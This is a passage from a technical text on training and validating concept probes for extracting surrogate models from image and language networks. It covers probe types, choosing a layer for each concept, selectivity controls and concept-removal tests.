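A careless split between training and test data can also make probes look worse than they are. For some of Agarwal's concepts, including causation and hedging, the negative examples are copies of the positive passages with the relevant words removed or replaced. Average AUROC on these two concepts was about 0.4, clearly below chance. Scores would be near 0.5 if the models barely represented these concepts, as Agarwal concludes. A more likely cause is that the split put passages in the training set and their copies in the test set. A probe that had learned to associate a passage's topic with the label "yes" would then wrongly label the copy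 "yes" too.

With very few examples, an analyst can hold them out one at a time. Harada and Hamada had only 60 questionnaire items, so they trained each probe on 59 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every item had been held out once.

### Difference of class means

The simplest probe requires no training. The analyst averages the activations of the examples with the concept, subtracts the average of the examples without it, and uses the result as w:

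w = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference of means ignores how widely the activations vary within each class. Suppose a concept raises two entries by 1 each, but the entries also vary for unrelated reasons, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The difference of means weights both equally, so the noise in the first entry obscures the signal in the second. If the noise is normally distributed, AUROC is about 0.56. Dividing each weight by the entry's variance raises it to 0.76.

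Sadeghi and Becker studied the general form of this correction:

w ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A very large r gives the plain difference of means, and a smaller r corrects more strongly for the spread within the classes. For truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, the best correction reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. In Lee and colleagues' data, a similar correction closed 73% of the gap between the difference of means and regularised logistic regression.

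More examples make the direction steadier, but they do not remove this disadvantage. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) and *α-TCAV* (2026) both derive a variance proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, for the difference of means as well as for logistic regression. But the difference of means still settles on the direction between the two averages, which may not be the direction that separates the classes best.

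The table gives the AUROC of different probes. The middle column shows results for logistic regression or a difference of means corrected for spread, and the last column for probes that are small neural networks. Bhandari and colleagues' figures are for validation data.

| Study | Concept | Difference of means | Other linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The answer is invented | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
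| Nolting and colleagues | Sex of a gorilla | 0.77 | 0.91 | – |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truth, sentiment | 0.60–0.89 | 0.96–0.98 | – |
| Bhandari and colleagues | "True" or "False" fits the answer | 0.54–0.66 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Agarwal | Average of 17 concepts | 0.737 | 0.731 | – |

Agarwal's result is the exception, but the gap is tiny and the average includes the concepts that scored below chance. The difference of means is still useful as a quick baseline, or when there are too few examples to estimate the spread. Sadeghi and Becker also found that directions close to it work better for changing a model's behaviour, a different task from predicting a concept.

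### Linear support vector machine

A linear support vector machine also computes w·a + b, but it minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b))

where yᵢ is +1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the others, and C sets how much errors count. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary add nothing to the sum. The boundary therefore depends only on the examples close to it or on the wrong side, which are called support vectors.

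In the second half of the gorilla network, support vector machines and logistic regression had nearly identical AUROC, and their weights pointed in almost the same direction. One theoretical reason to expect this, as Sadeghi and Becker note, is that if the classes are separable and the penalty is weak, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes, which is also the direction a support vector machine is trained to find.

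The choice of classifier depends on what the analyst needs. Logistic regression directly outputs probabilities, which a surrogate can use. A support vector machine identifies the examples that determine the boundary. In the gorilla study, blackbacks (maturing males that can look like adult females) were about four times as common among these examples as in the training data. The analyst can also use these examples to decide which labels to check first.

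### Label spreading

The probes above learn only from labelled examples. Label spreading also uses unlabelled ones, on the assumption that inputs with similar activations have the same concept value. The analyst computes a matrix S of similarities between all pairs of inputs, scaled so that inputs with many close neighbours do not dominate. A second matrix Y has a row for each input and a column for each concept value, with a 1 for each known label and zeros elsewhere. Starting from F = Y, the algorithm repeats

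F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y

until F stops changing, and then gives each input the value with the highest score in its row. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the neighbours count compared with the original labels.

This works well if inputs with the same concept value form clusters. Kazhdan and colleagues plotted the dSprites activations in two dimensions and found such clusters for shape in the dense layers. In the network trained on CUB, a dataset of bird images, different concept values still overlapped in the late layers. They used logistic regression for CUB because it worked better there.

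### Non-linear probes

A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary. If striped shirts and zebras form two clusters, with plain objects between them, no flat boundary separates striped from plain. A concept activation region can handle this case. The analyst trains a support vector machine with a kernel K, a function that measures how similar two lists of activations are. The region consists of all activations a for which

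Σ βᵢ yᵢ K(aᵢ, a) + b > 0

where training sets the weights βᵢ. If K falls off quickly with distance, each example affects only its surroundings, and the region can have several separate parts. A small neural network is another kind of non-linear probe.

Recent results on language models mostly favour linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared five kinds of probe, including nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and neural networks, on 113 yes-or-no concepts, and logistic regression was often the best. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a neural network came within 0.002 of logistic regression. But in two of Agarwal's three models, a neural network scored at least 0.03 higher than a linear probe on toxicity, deference, frustration and the sentiment of film reviews.

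Bhandari and colleagues report larger gains, of 0.05 to 0.10 on test data, and conclude that a single direction misses part of the information about correctness. But their labels put linear probes at a disadvantage. To stop probes from relying on features such as answer length, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and had the probe predict whether that word was right. Suppose the network stores the answer's correctness as +1 or −1 in one entry, and the added word as +1 or −1 in another. The label then depends on the product of the two, and no weighted sum of them has the right sign in all four cases. A linear probe can succeed only if the network has already compared the word with the answer. A neural network probe can make the comparison itself, so some of its advantage may come from its own computation.

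The main objection to non-linear probes is that the more a probe can compute itself, the weaker its success is as evidence of what the network has computed. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason, after finding that non-linear ones raised accuracy but led to the same conclusions. For an extracted model, it is sensible to start with logistic regression and switch to a non-linear probe only for concepts where it does clearly better on held-out data.

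### How well CME's probes predicted the concepts

On dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues' probes had high accuracy for the concepts each task requires (shape in Task 1, shape and scale in Task 2) and low accuracy for the others.

The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. Chance accuracy is one in three for shape but one in sixteen for horizontal position, and 100 labelled images provide only about six examples of each position. The network could contain information about position that the probe had too few examples to find. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* argues that, for probes in general, a failure to detect a concept is meaningful only if the test could have detected it. The comparison for scale is fairer because both networks were tested with the same number of labels and the same type of probe. The probes predicted scale well from the network trained to distinguish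 sizes and poorly from the other, so the difference must come largely from the networks.

For CUB, Kazhdan and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each of the 112 concepts and averaged the scores:

| Concept predictor | Average F1 over five runs |
|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 92% ± 0.5 |
| CME | 86.3% ± 2.0 |
| Net2Vec | 85.9% ± 2.3 |

The gap between CME and Net2Vec is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the scores do not show that either is better. "Now You See Me (CME): Concept-based Model Extraction" suggests that the gap is small partly because the concepts are yes-or-no, and partly because the last convolutional layer of such a deep network holds most of the high-level features, which leaves CME little to gain from other layers. The bottleneck model did better, but its training included the concept labels.

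### Why average accuracy can mislead

A surrogate often needs several correct concepts at once, such as shape and scale in Task 2. Suppose the probes predict each with 90% accuracy. At least one concept is wrong on 10% of images if the probes fail on the same images, but on 20% if they fail on different ones. In the second case, a surrogate that needs both values can be right on at most 80% of images, unless a wrong value happens to produce the right output. Average concept accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't show how often both concepts are correct.

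Kazhdan and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called misprediction overlap, the share of inputs with at least m wrong concepts:

MPO(m) = (1/n) · Σ 1[eᵢ ≥ m]

where eᵢ is the number of relevant concepts predicted wrongly for input i. Adding up MPO(1), MPO(2) and so on up to MPO(k) gives the average number of errors per input, so the measure contains everything that average accuracy does, and also shows how the errors are distributed. For example, an average accuracy of 96.4% on 112 concepts means about four errors per photograph. There could be four in every photograph, or forty in a tenth of them and none in the rest. MPO(1) would be 100% in the first case and 10% in the second.

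On CUB, CME got at least four concepts wrong in 25% of the held-out photographs (its misprediction overlap at m = 4). Net2Vec's misprediction overlap was within one percentage point of CME's for every m, and the bottleneck model's was lower.

The harm these errors do depends on which concepts they affect. Kazhdan and colleagues counted all 112 concepts as relevant, although a surrogate may give some of them almost no weight. Some apparent errors may correctly describe the photograph, since the labels record what is typical of the species. Once a surrogate exists, an analyst can recalculate the measure for only the concepts with large weights and check a sample of the errors against the photographs.

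## Choosing the layer for each concept

After training, the analyst has a probe for every concept at every layer and must decide which layer to read each concept from. CME's rule is to take the layer whose probe makes the fewest errors:

lⁱ = argmin over l of error(gᵢˡ)

Here gᵢˡ is the probe for concept i at layer l, and argmin stands for the layer at which the error is smallest. The concept predictor then applies each chosen probe to the activations of its own layer:

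p̂(x) = (g₁(activations of x at layer l¹), …, g_k(activations of x at layer lᵏ))

The following error rates are an invented example with three concepts and four layers. The analyst tested every probe on the same 400 photographs, none of them from the training set.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing colour | **8.0%** | 10.0% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Beak shape | 30.0% | 19.0% | 10.5% | **10.0%** |
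| Crest | 24.0% | 12.0% | **9.0%** | 14.0% |
| Average | 20.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 13.7% |

CME's rule assigns wing colour to layer 1, beak shape to layer 4 and crest to layer 3, for an average error of 9.0%. If all three concepts had to share one layer, the best choice would be layer 3, with an average error of 10.8%, although it is the best layer only for crest. On the photographs used to choose the layers, choosing separately can never give a higher average error than sharing one layer, because each concept gets the layer with its lowest error.

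When a concept is rare, a probe that always predicts "no" may have the lowest error, so an analyst can instead choose the layer that does best on a score that does not favor such a probe. Goldberg and colleagues choose the layer with the highest F1 score for each concept, and Sadeghi and Becker compare layers by AUROC.

### Near-ties and optimistic scores

An error rate e measured on n examples has a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/n). For an error rate of 10% on 400 photographs, that is 1.5 percentage points. In the example, the beak-shape probes at layers 3 and 4 made 42 and 40 mistakes, a difference of half a percentage point.

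Both probes were tested on the same photographs, so the analyst can compare them more precisely by looking only at the photographs that exactly one of them got wrong. Suppose the layer 3 probe alone was wrong on 16 and the layer 4 probe alone on 14. Thirty tosses of a fair coin often split this evenly. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √30/400, or 1.4 points, so the data give almost no reason to prefer layer 4. Listing every layer within one standard error of the best is more informative than reporting layer 4 as a finding about the network.

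Picking the lowest of many measured errors also makes the chosen layer look better than it is. Suppose the true error is 10% at each of ten layers, and the analyst tests each layer on a different set of 400 photographs. Some measured errors will fall below 10% by chance, and the lowest of the ten will average just under 8%. If the analyst uses the same photographs for every layer, the measured errors rise and fall together and the bias is smaller. If their correlation is 0.75, the bias is about half as large, and the lowest measured error averages about 9%. Trying ten regularisation strengths at each of 32 layers gives 320 candidates, which increases the bias further.

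The remedy is to split the labelled examples into three sets: a training set for the probes, a validation set for choosing the layer and the regularisation, and a test set that the analyst uses only once, to measure the error of the chosen probes. Goldberg and colleagues follow this scheme. Sadeghi and Becker checked how much a similar shortcut had inflated their scores. At each layer, they had used the same held-out data to pick the best of six probe directions and to report its score. When they picked the direction on one part of these data and scored it on the other, the results barely changed, and the best layer changed in only one case, by a margin of 0.002. With 1,000 reviews and 2,938 answers held out and only six candidates per layer, the shortcut could do little to inflate the scores. An analyst with 100 labels and dozens of layers should expect more inflation.

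Kazhdan and colleagues define the loss in their rule as the error rate, but do not specify which examples to compute it on. Training examples would be a bad choice, because a probe with more weights than examples can fit them perfectly at every layer, leaving all layers tied. For dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues had only 100 labelled images. If 20 are held back, each mistake changes the error rate by 5 percentage points. Cross-validation, which holds back each part of the data in turn, uses all 100, but at an error rate of 10% the standard error is still 3 percentage points, so it can reveal only large differences between layers.

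### Layer profiles in image networks

Chyung and colleagues compared the four main blocks of ResNet50. They trained classifiers for about 200 concepts from the Broden images, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would be right half the time. The third block had the highest average accuracy, 0.844, and the most classifiers above their cut-off of 0.75. The decision trees fitted to its concepts also agreed with the network most often. The fourth block, which is closest to the output, did worse. One plausible reason is that its filters specialise in distinguishing ImageNet's object categories, and many of Broden's colours and materials matter little for that task.

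An average over 200 concepts identifies the best compromise, like layer 3 in the invented example, but doesn't show which layer is best for each concept. Chyung and colleagues found that colours were generally the easiest concepts to predict, whichever block they used. They left for future work the question of which kinds of concept each layer is best for.

CME chooses a layer separately for each concept. Kazhdan and colleagues illustrated the results with t-SNE, which plots inputs with similar activations close together in two dimensions. In the dSprites network for Task 2, the values of shape and scale form clearer groups towards the output, and CME reads both concepts from the final dense layers. For the bird network, they plotted six layers and the five concepts with the largest weights. All five concepts separate much better after Mixed_7c, the last convolutional block. These plots are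 only a rough guide, because reducing the activations to two dimensions can hide a boundary that a probe easily finds in two thousand dimensions.

In both test beds, the plotted concepts are clearest near the output. The plots show little of the spread over early and late layers that motivated CME's choice of a separate layer for each concept. But they cover only concepts that matter for the task. Early layers are more likely to be the best choice for concepts the task doesn't require, because the network may discard these before its output.

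A probe can predict the cleaned CUB labels by recognising the species. This may also push the choice of layer towards the output, where the species should be easiest to recognise. The lowest-error rule would then select a late layer even if an earlier one contained more information about the wing in the photograph. A surrogate that used "wing colour" read from the last layers could therefore be using the network's species prediction as well. An analyst can test for this by choosing the layers again with the original marks for each photograph, or with species absent from the probes' training data. If the best layer moves towards the input, the first choice probably relied on species information.

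### Why accuracy levels off in transformers

In a plain convolutional network, each layer replaces the activations of the layer before. A transformer layer adds to them:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (output of layer l)

The running sum h is the residual stream. If layer 10 adds information about sentiment, that information is still in the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it or obscures it with larger additions. Probe accuracy therefore tends to rise over the early layers and then stay nearly level. ResNet50 also adds layer outputs to a running sum, but it shrinks the image and changes the number of filters between its main blocks, so less information passes through unchanged.

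Sadeghi and Becker measured AUROC at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their three concepts were whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether the model answers a question correctly in at least one of six attempts. From three eighths of the depth onwards, AUROC for a given model and concept varied by at most 0.04. For the third concept in Llama, AUROC was 0.915 at layer 14 and 0.921 at layer 28 of 32, the best layer tested. Under CME's rule, the probe would go at layer 28, twice as deep, for a gain of 0.006. The 95% intervals of the two layers overlap, as they do for the other eight combinations of model and concept.

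They chose in advance to use one layer for all concepts, at about 0.44 of the depth. Averaged over the concepts, its AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. For these three concepts, then, sharing one layer, the compromise that CME was designed to avoid, barely lowers AUROC. But all three depend on the meaning of a whole text, and a list that mixed spelling, grammar and topic might show larger differences.

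Goldberg and colleagues found a similar profile in vision and text transformers with a different measure. They took the tokens that belong to a concept, such as the image patches covering a dog, and measured the share that score higher than 98% of the tokens from inputs without the concept. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labelled materials, this share grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, at about 0.4 on average. To save computation, they tested only six to nine depths per model. For images in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, they used nine roughly evenly spaced depths, from 2% to 100% of the way through. This spacing locates the best layer only to within about an eighth of the depth, but where the scores have levelled off, a nearby layer is almost as accurate. Choosing among fewer layers also inflates the chosen layer's score less.

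### Centre of mass

When many layers are nearly tied, the position of the best one can jump around from one test set to the next. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, therefore also used a summary of the whole profile, the accuracy-weighted average of the layer numbers:

centre of mass = Σ l·aₗ / Σ aₗ

Here aₗ is the probe's test accuracy at layer l, with layers numbered from 0 to L − 1. Dividing the result by L − 1 puts it on a scale from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer), so networks of different depths can be compared.

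They trained probes to predict whether two words are synonyms, opposites, a specific term and a more general one (such as "dog" and "animal"), the reverse, or unrelated. In Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the centre of mass was close to 0.5 for every relation. The best layers differed between relations and models without a consistent order, and their confidence intervals were wide.

Diera and Scherp conclude that most of the evidence sits in the middle layers, but a centre of mass near 0.5 is weak support for this. If accuracy is the same at every layer, the centre is exactly 0.5. It also stays close to 0.5 in much more lopsided cases, because accuracy at chance level counts as weight. Take a yes-or-no concept and five layers with accuracies of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Only the last layer contains any information about the concept, yet the centre of mass is

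(0·0.5 + 1·0.5 + 2·0.5 + 3·0.5 + 4·0.9) / 2.9 ≈ 2.28

which is 0.57 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the analyst subtracts the chance accuracy of 0.5 from every layer first, the centre moves to 1, where it belongs. Even then the centre of mass only describes a profile. It can fall between two peaks, on a layer where the concept is hard to read, so it should not decide where to put a probe.

Their test of new wordings is more useful for choosing between layers with similar scores. They trained the probes on word pairs in three sentence patterns. On a fourth pattern, accuracy averaged over all layers of Llama fell from 0.72 to 0.47, while accuracy at the best layer held up. Layers that perform about equally on familiar text can differ widely on new text. When two layers are nearly tied, a small test set of a different kind is a better guide than a difference in the third decimal place of their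 original scores.

### Reading, forming and acting

Choosing the layer with the lowest probe error finds where a concept is easiest to read. In a transformer, this layer may be far from where the network forms the concept, because later layers can carry it forward without adding anything. It may also differ from the layer where changing the concept changes the output. One proposed way to find where the concept forms is to look for the steepest rise in the probe's score across layers. To find where the concept affects the output, the analyst has to alter the activations at each layer and observe how the output changes.

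#### The steepest rise

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, wanted to trace which computations make a concept readable, and so they looked for the layer that does most to build it up. The score of an input at layer l is

Sₗ = wₗ·hₗ

where wₗ is the difference of class means at that layer, scaled to length 1. They average this score over inputs that contain the concept and take the layer with the largest increase over the layer before:

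L_b = argmax over l of (mean Sₗ − mean Sₗ₋₁)

They call this the belief layer. Its accuracy must also be within 2–8% of the best layer's, a margin that leaves the analyst some discretion. The table gives the belief layers for four concepts and the probe accuracy at each. Each probe had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so chance is 50%.

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
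| Toxicity | layer 22 (90.0%) | layer 14 (90.9%) |
| Sentiment | layer 21 (80.1%) | layer 15 (63.0%) |
| The question needs several steps of reasoning | layer 15 (87.6%) | layer 9 (76.5%) |
| Truthfulness | layer 14 (88.2%) | layer 1 (55.2%) |

The formula always returns a layer, even when every layer predicts the concept poorly. For truthfulness in the Llama model, it returns layer 1 as the belief layer, but the accuracy there is 55.2%, which is too low to conclude that the model evaluates truth in that layer. Analysts should apply the formula only to concepts that at least one layer predicts well.

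Toxicity gives a more basic reason to doubt that a concept forms where its probe score rises most steeply. In both models, probes can already detect toxicity in early layers, and Palit and colleagues could predict much of the probe's score from features of the first layer, such as one that responds to strong expletives. Yet the steepest rise in Gemma comes at layer 22 of 25. A rise in the score can reflect amplification as well as new information. Suppose the average scores with and without the concept are +1 and −1 at one layer and +10 and −10 at the next, and the spread within each class also grows tenfold. The two classes overlap as much as before, so a probe is no more accurate, but the average score with the concept has risen by 9. Activations in the residual stream often grow with depth, so choosing the steepest rise would favour late layers. Dividing the gap between the two classes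 by the spread within them would remove this effect. A jump in both that ratio and accuracy would be better evidence that the concept forms at that layer.

#### Waiting until the direction settles

Henry (2026) observes in *Geometric Evolution Maps* that the direction representing a concept changes from layer to layer. If the direction is still changing at the layer that best separates texts with and without the concept, a later layer might give a more reliable direction. The second version of the study, from August 2026, tests this on 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency, in 29 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For nearly all concepts, the study uses 250 pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without.

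At each layer, the concept's direction u(l) is the difference of class means, scaled to length 1. The turn from one layer to the next is

ω(l) = 1 − |u(l)·u(l − 1)|

which is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. A separate quantity measures how far apart the classes are, relative to the spread within them:

S(l) = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / √(½(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀))

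The trace tr Σ adds up the variances of all entries within a class. As a curve over the layers, S typically has one to three peaks. Henry cuts the network into segments at the low points between these peaks, takes the direction at the last layer of a segment as the settled one, and defines the handoff layer as the layer after it:

L_H = min(end of segment + 1, N − 1)

N is the number of layers, which are numbered from 0. The formula does not use the turn ω. The first version of the study described the boundary as the last layer at which ω exceeded 0.05, but the software never applied that threshold, and the second version corrects the description. The handoff layer is therefore the first layer after a dip in separation, and whether the direction has stopped turning there must be measured separately.

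The direction turns substantially within a segment. The cosine between the directions at the start and end averages 0.285, where 1 would mean no change. Sampling noise explains little of this, since two estimates from separate halves of the pairs had a cosine of about 0.97 at the peak layer in seven models. That check somewhat understates the noise, because the direction is noisier at the start of a segment than at the peak. After the segment, the direction is steadier but not fixed. The cosine between the settled direction and the direction at the handoff layer averages 0.828, and it exceeds 0.85 in only about half the cases. These figures exclude the 45% of segments that end at the network's last layer and so have no next layer.

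To compare layers, Henry removed the concept's direction u from the activations,

h′ = h − (h·u)u

and measured how much of the separation between the classes remained at the final layer. One run removed the settled directions at the handoff layers, and another removed the directions at the peaks of S, with one layer per segment in both. Removal at the handoff layers left less separation in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, or 69.2%. A test on the win rates of the 29 models gave p = 0.0013.

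Depth alone could explain this result, however, because the handoff layer is never earlier than the peak. Removing a direction later in the network leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept before the measurement. Henry therefore repeated the comparison with control layers at about the same depth as the handoff layers. The handoff layers did better in 263 of 493 cases, or 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). This control is imperfect because the last segment always runs to the end of the network, so 453 of the 493 cases needed at least one control layer from inside a segment. But the direction should still be turning inside a segment, so the handoff layers should have done clearly better if settling mattered much.

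An earlier control had given the opposite result, with the handoff layers doing better in 94.5% of 382 cases. But it compared removal at several handoff layers, 2.57 on average, with removal at a single control layer, which was usually also shallower. The advantage disappeared when both sets had the same number of layers at similar depths. In a further test on 13 models, the handoff layers did better than randomly placed layers in 76.5% of cases, but the random layers were not matched for depth. In three of the models, the handoff layers did worse for most concepts.

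All these figures measure how much separation an intervention removes. Henry did not compare probe accuracy at the handoff layer with accuracy at other layers, and designed an experiment on what the models write but did not run it. The removal measure can also fail altogether. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the direction did not make the concept harder to decode (the AUROC was about 0.95 before and after), because 250 pairs were too few to estimate the direction well in that model. In GPT-2, removal at the handoff layers increased the separation for 12 of the 17 concepts.

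The study gives no reason to prefer the handoff layer to the layer with the lowest error when building an extracted model. A direction that changes between layers does no harm as long as the analyst trains and uses each probe at the same layer, but it rules out training a probe at one layer and applying its weights at another.

#### Where changing a concept changes the output

Sadeghi and Becker intervened at the same ten depths where they had trained probes. They took the difference between the class means, scaled it to a tenth of the activations' length in Llama and Qwen and a hundredth in Gemma, and added it to the activations of one layer. For truthfulness, they measured how much this raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive against negative next words, so the two effects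 have different units. The table shows seven of the ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Depth | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 0.3125 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
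| 0.625 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

At seven eighths of the depth, a probe still separates true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.937, but pushing the activations along the truth concept there has almost no effect on which answer the model prefers. That effect is greatest at about 0.31 of the depth in Llama and 0.44 in Qwen and Gemma, and it collapses soon afterwards in all three. The effect of sentiment is largest at the deepest layer tested in Llama and Qwen, while in Gemma it peaks halfway through the model and then declines to a little over half its peak. The two concepts may differ partly because a push towards positive words can act directly on the next word, even in a late layer, whereas preferring a correct answer probably depends on further processing. Side effects on unrelated text also varied between layers, so the comparison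 of depths is not perfectly fair, but this is unlikely to account for the fortyfold drop in the truth effect.

A layer where a concept forms does not necessarily control the model's output. When Palit and colleagues removed the features that a toxicity probe's score depended on, the model still produced the same next word.

A surrogate model needs accurate concept values, so the choice of layer for each concept should start with the lowest validation error. Layers with nearly equal error can then be compared by how much interventions there change the network's output. In Llama, moving the truthfulness probe from 0.44 to 0.31 of the depth lowers AUROC by 0.014 and puts the probe where interventions have the largest effect on the answer. That small loss is acceptable if the surrogate is meant to describe what the network uses as well as match its outputs. A probe near the end of the network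 would score almost as well, but the surrogate would then depend on information that can no longer affect the answer much.

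## Checking that the network holds and uses the concept

A wing-colour probe may be 90% accurate on new photographs because the probe itself learned to extract wing colour from activations that contain little more than a copy of the image. Or the network may encode wing colour at that layer but never use it to name the species. To find out what the network contributes, the analyst compares the probe with probes trained on meaningless labels, on an untrained network or on the raw input. The analyst then tests whether the network uses the concept by changing the activations and observing the output.

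### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn any property that can be worked out from the activations, even if the network has done nothing to compute it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability with labels that are random but consistent. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb throughout. Grammar doesn't help with such labels. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

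selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network memorised most of the random tags, so it could have memorised many of the real ones too. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task therefore mean little. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, did not make it more selective.

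Selectivity can also help to choose between layers with similar accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. CME's rule would choose the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get part of their accuracy from recognising individual words, which is easier close to the input.

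Analysts can build similar controls for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it answers directly will correct the answer. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the step. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same step. A probe that recognised only the step would do equally well with real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes did better with the real ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

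For CUB, the shortcut is to predict wing colour from the species. An analyst can test for this by giving each species a random "wing colour", the same for all its photographs, and training a probe to predict it. If this probe does nearly as well as the real wing-colour probe, the real one may be using the shortcut. If the original marks for each photograph are available, the analyst can also shuffle them within each species.

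Low selectivity does not prove that the network lacks the concept. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads parts of speech by prompting a language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone, since activations that identify the word make memorising easier for any probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly treats a probe's success as ambiguous when its selectivity is low.

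### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A network with random weights still passes on much of the information in its input. If a probe does as well on its activations as on those of the trained network, training did not make the concept easier to read. Hewitt and Liang tested this by replacing ELMo's context-processing layers with a single untrained layer. A linear probe on that layer predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than a percentage point below the trained layers. The difference was larger for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, where accuracy was 79.9% for the untrained layer and 89.7% and 84.5% for the two trained ones. The untrained layer received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so the baseline still benefited from some training.

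An input-only baseline is a classifier that doesn't use the network's layers. It could be trained on pixels or average colours for images, and on word counts or averaged word vectors for text. Abdelwahab and colleagues got 87% accuracy for ambition with averaged word vectors, so most of their probes' success does not require the layers of Llama-3-8B.

They also ran three control experiments. In two of them, they randomised either the training labels or the input tokens, and accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50%. They conclude that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves, but these results are weak evidence for this, because a probe that relied only on vocabulary would also drop to 50%. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are a better test because each word always gets the same tag, so a probe can learn them.

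In the third experiment, Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations so that the probe had fewer weights. At layer 15, accuracy was 74% with 20 weights, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. A probe with 20 weights can hardly memorise thousands of sentences, so its accuracy is better evidence that the activations contain the information in a simple form. It does not show that the model computed this information, because a linear probe also did well on the averaged word vectors.

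### Removing a concept

Even if a probe passes all these comparisons, the network may ignore the concept. The most direct test is to remove the concept from the activations, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes. The usual method subtracts the part of the activations along the probe's direction. If the output stays the same, the analyst concludes that the network does not need the concept.

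Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this conclusion can be wrong because the concept is still there after the removal. In one task, small networks read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A probe read this from one network with 98.7% accuracy before the removal, and a newly trained probe reached 98.8% afterward. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer has two entries with activations (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry, and so can the rest of the network.

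A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what is left, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. In the odd-or-even task, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. The iterative method reduced it by 97% in a Mamba-2 network. It removed 66 of the layer's 128 directions on average, and removing the same number of random directions did not reduce accuracy. The networks were trained to give this concept as their answer, so they would be expected to depend on it, but removing one direction had suggested that they did not.

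Removing many directions can also destroy other information. In another task, networks track how deeply brackets are nested. Removing 100 directions chosen by probes eliminated 93% of a transformer's above-chance accuracy, but removing 100 random directions eliminated 59%. With only 32 directions, the losses were 83% and 4%, which makes the effect of the concept much clearer.

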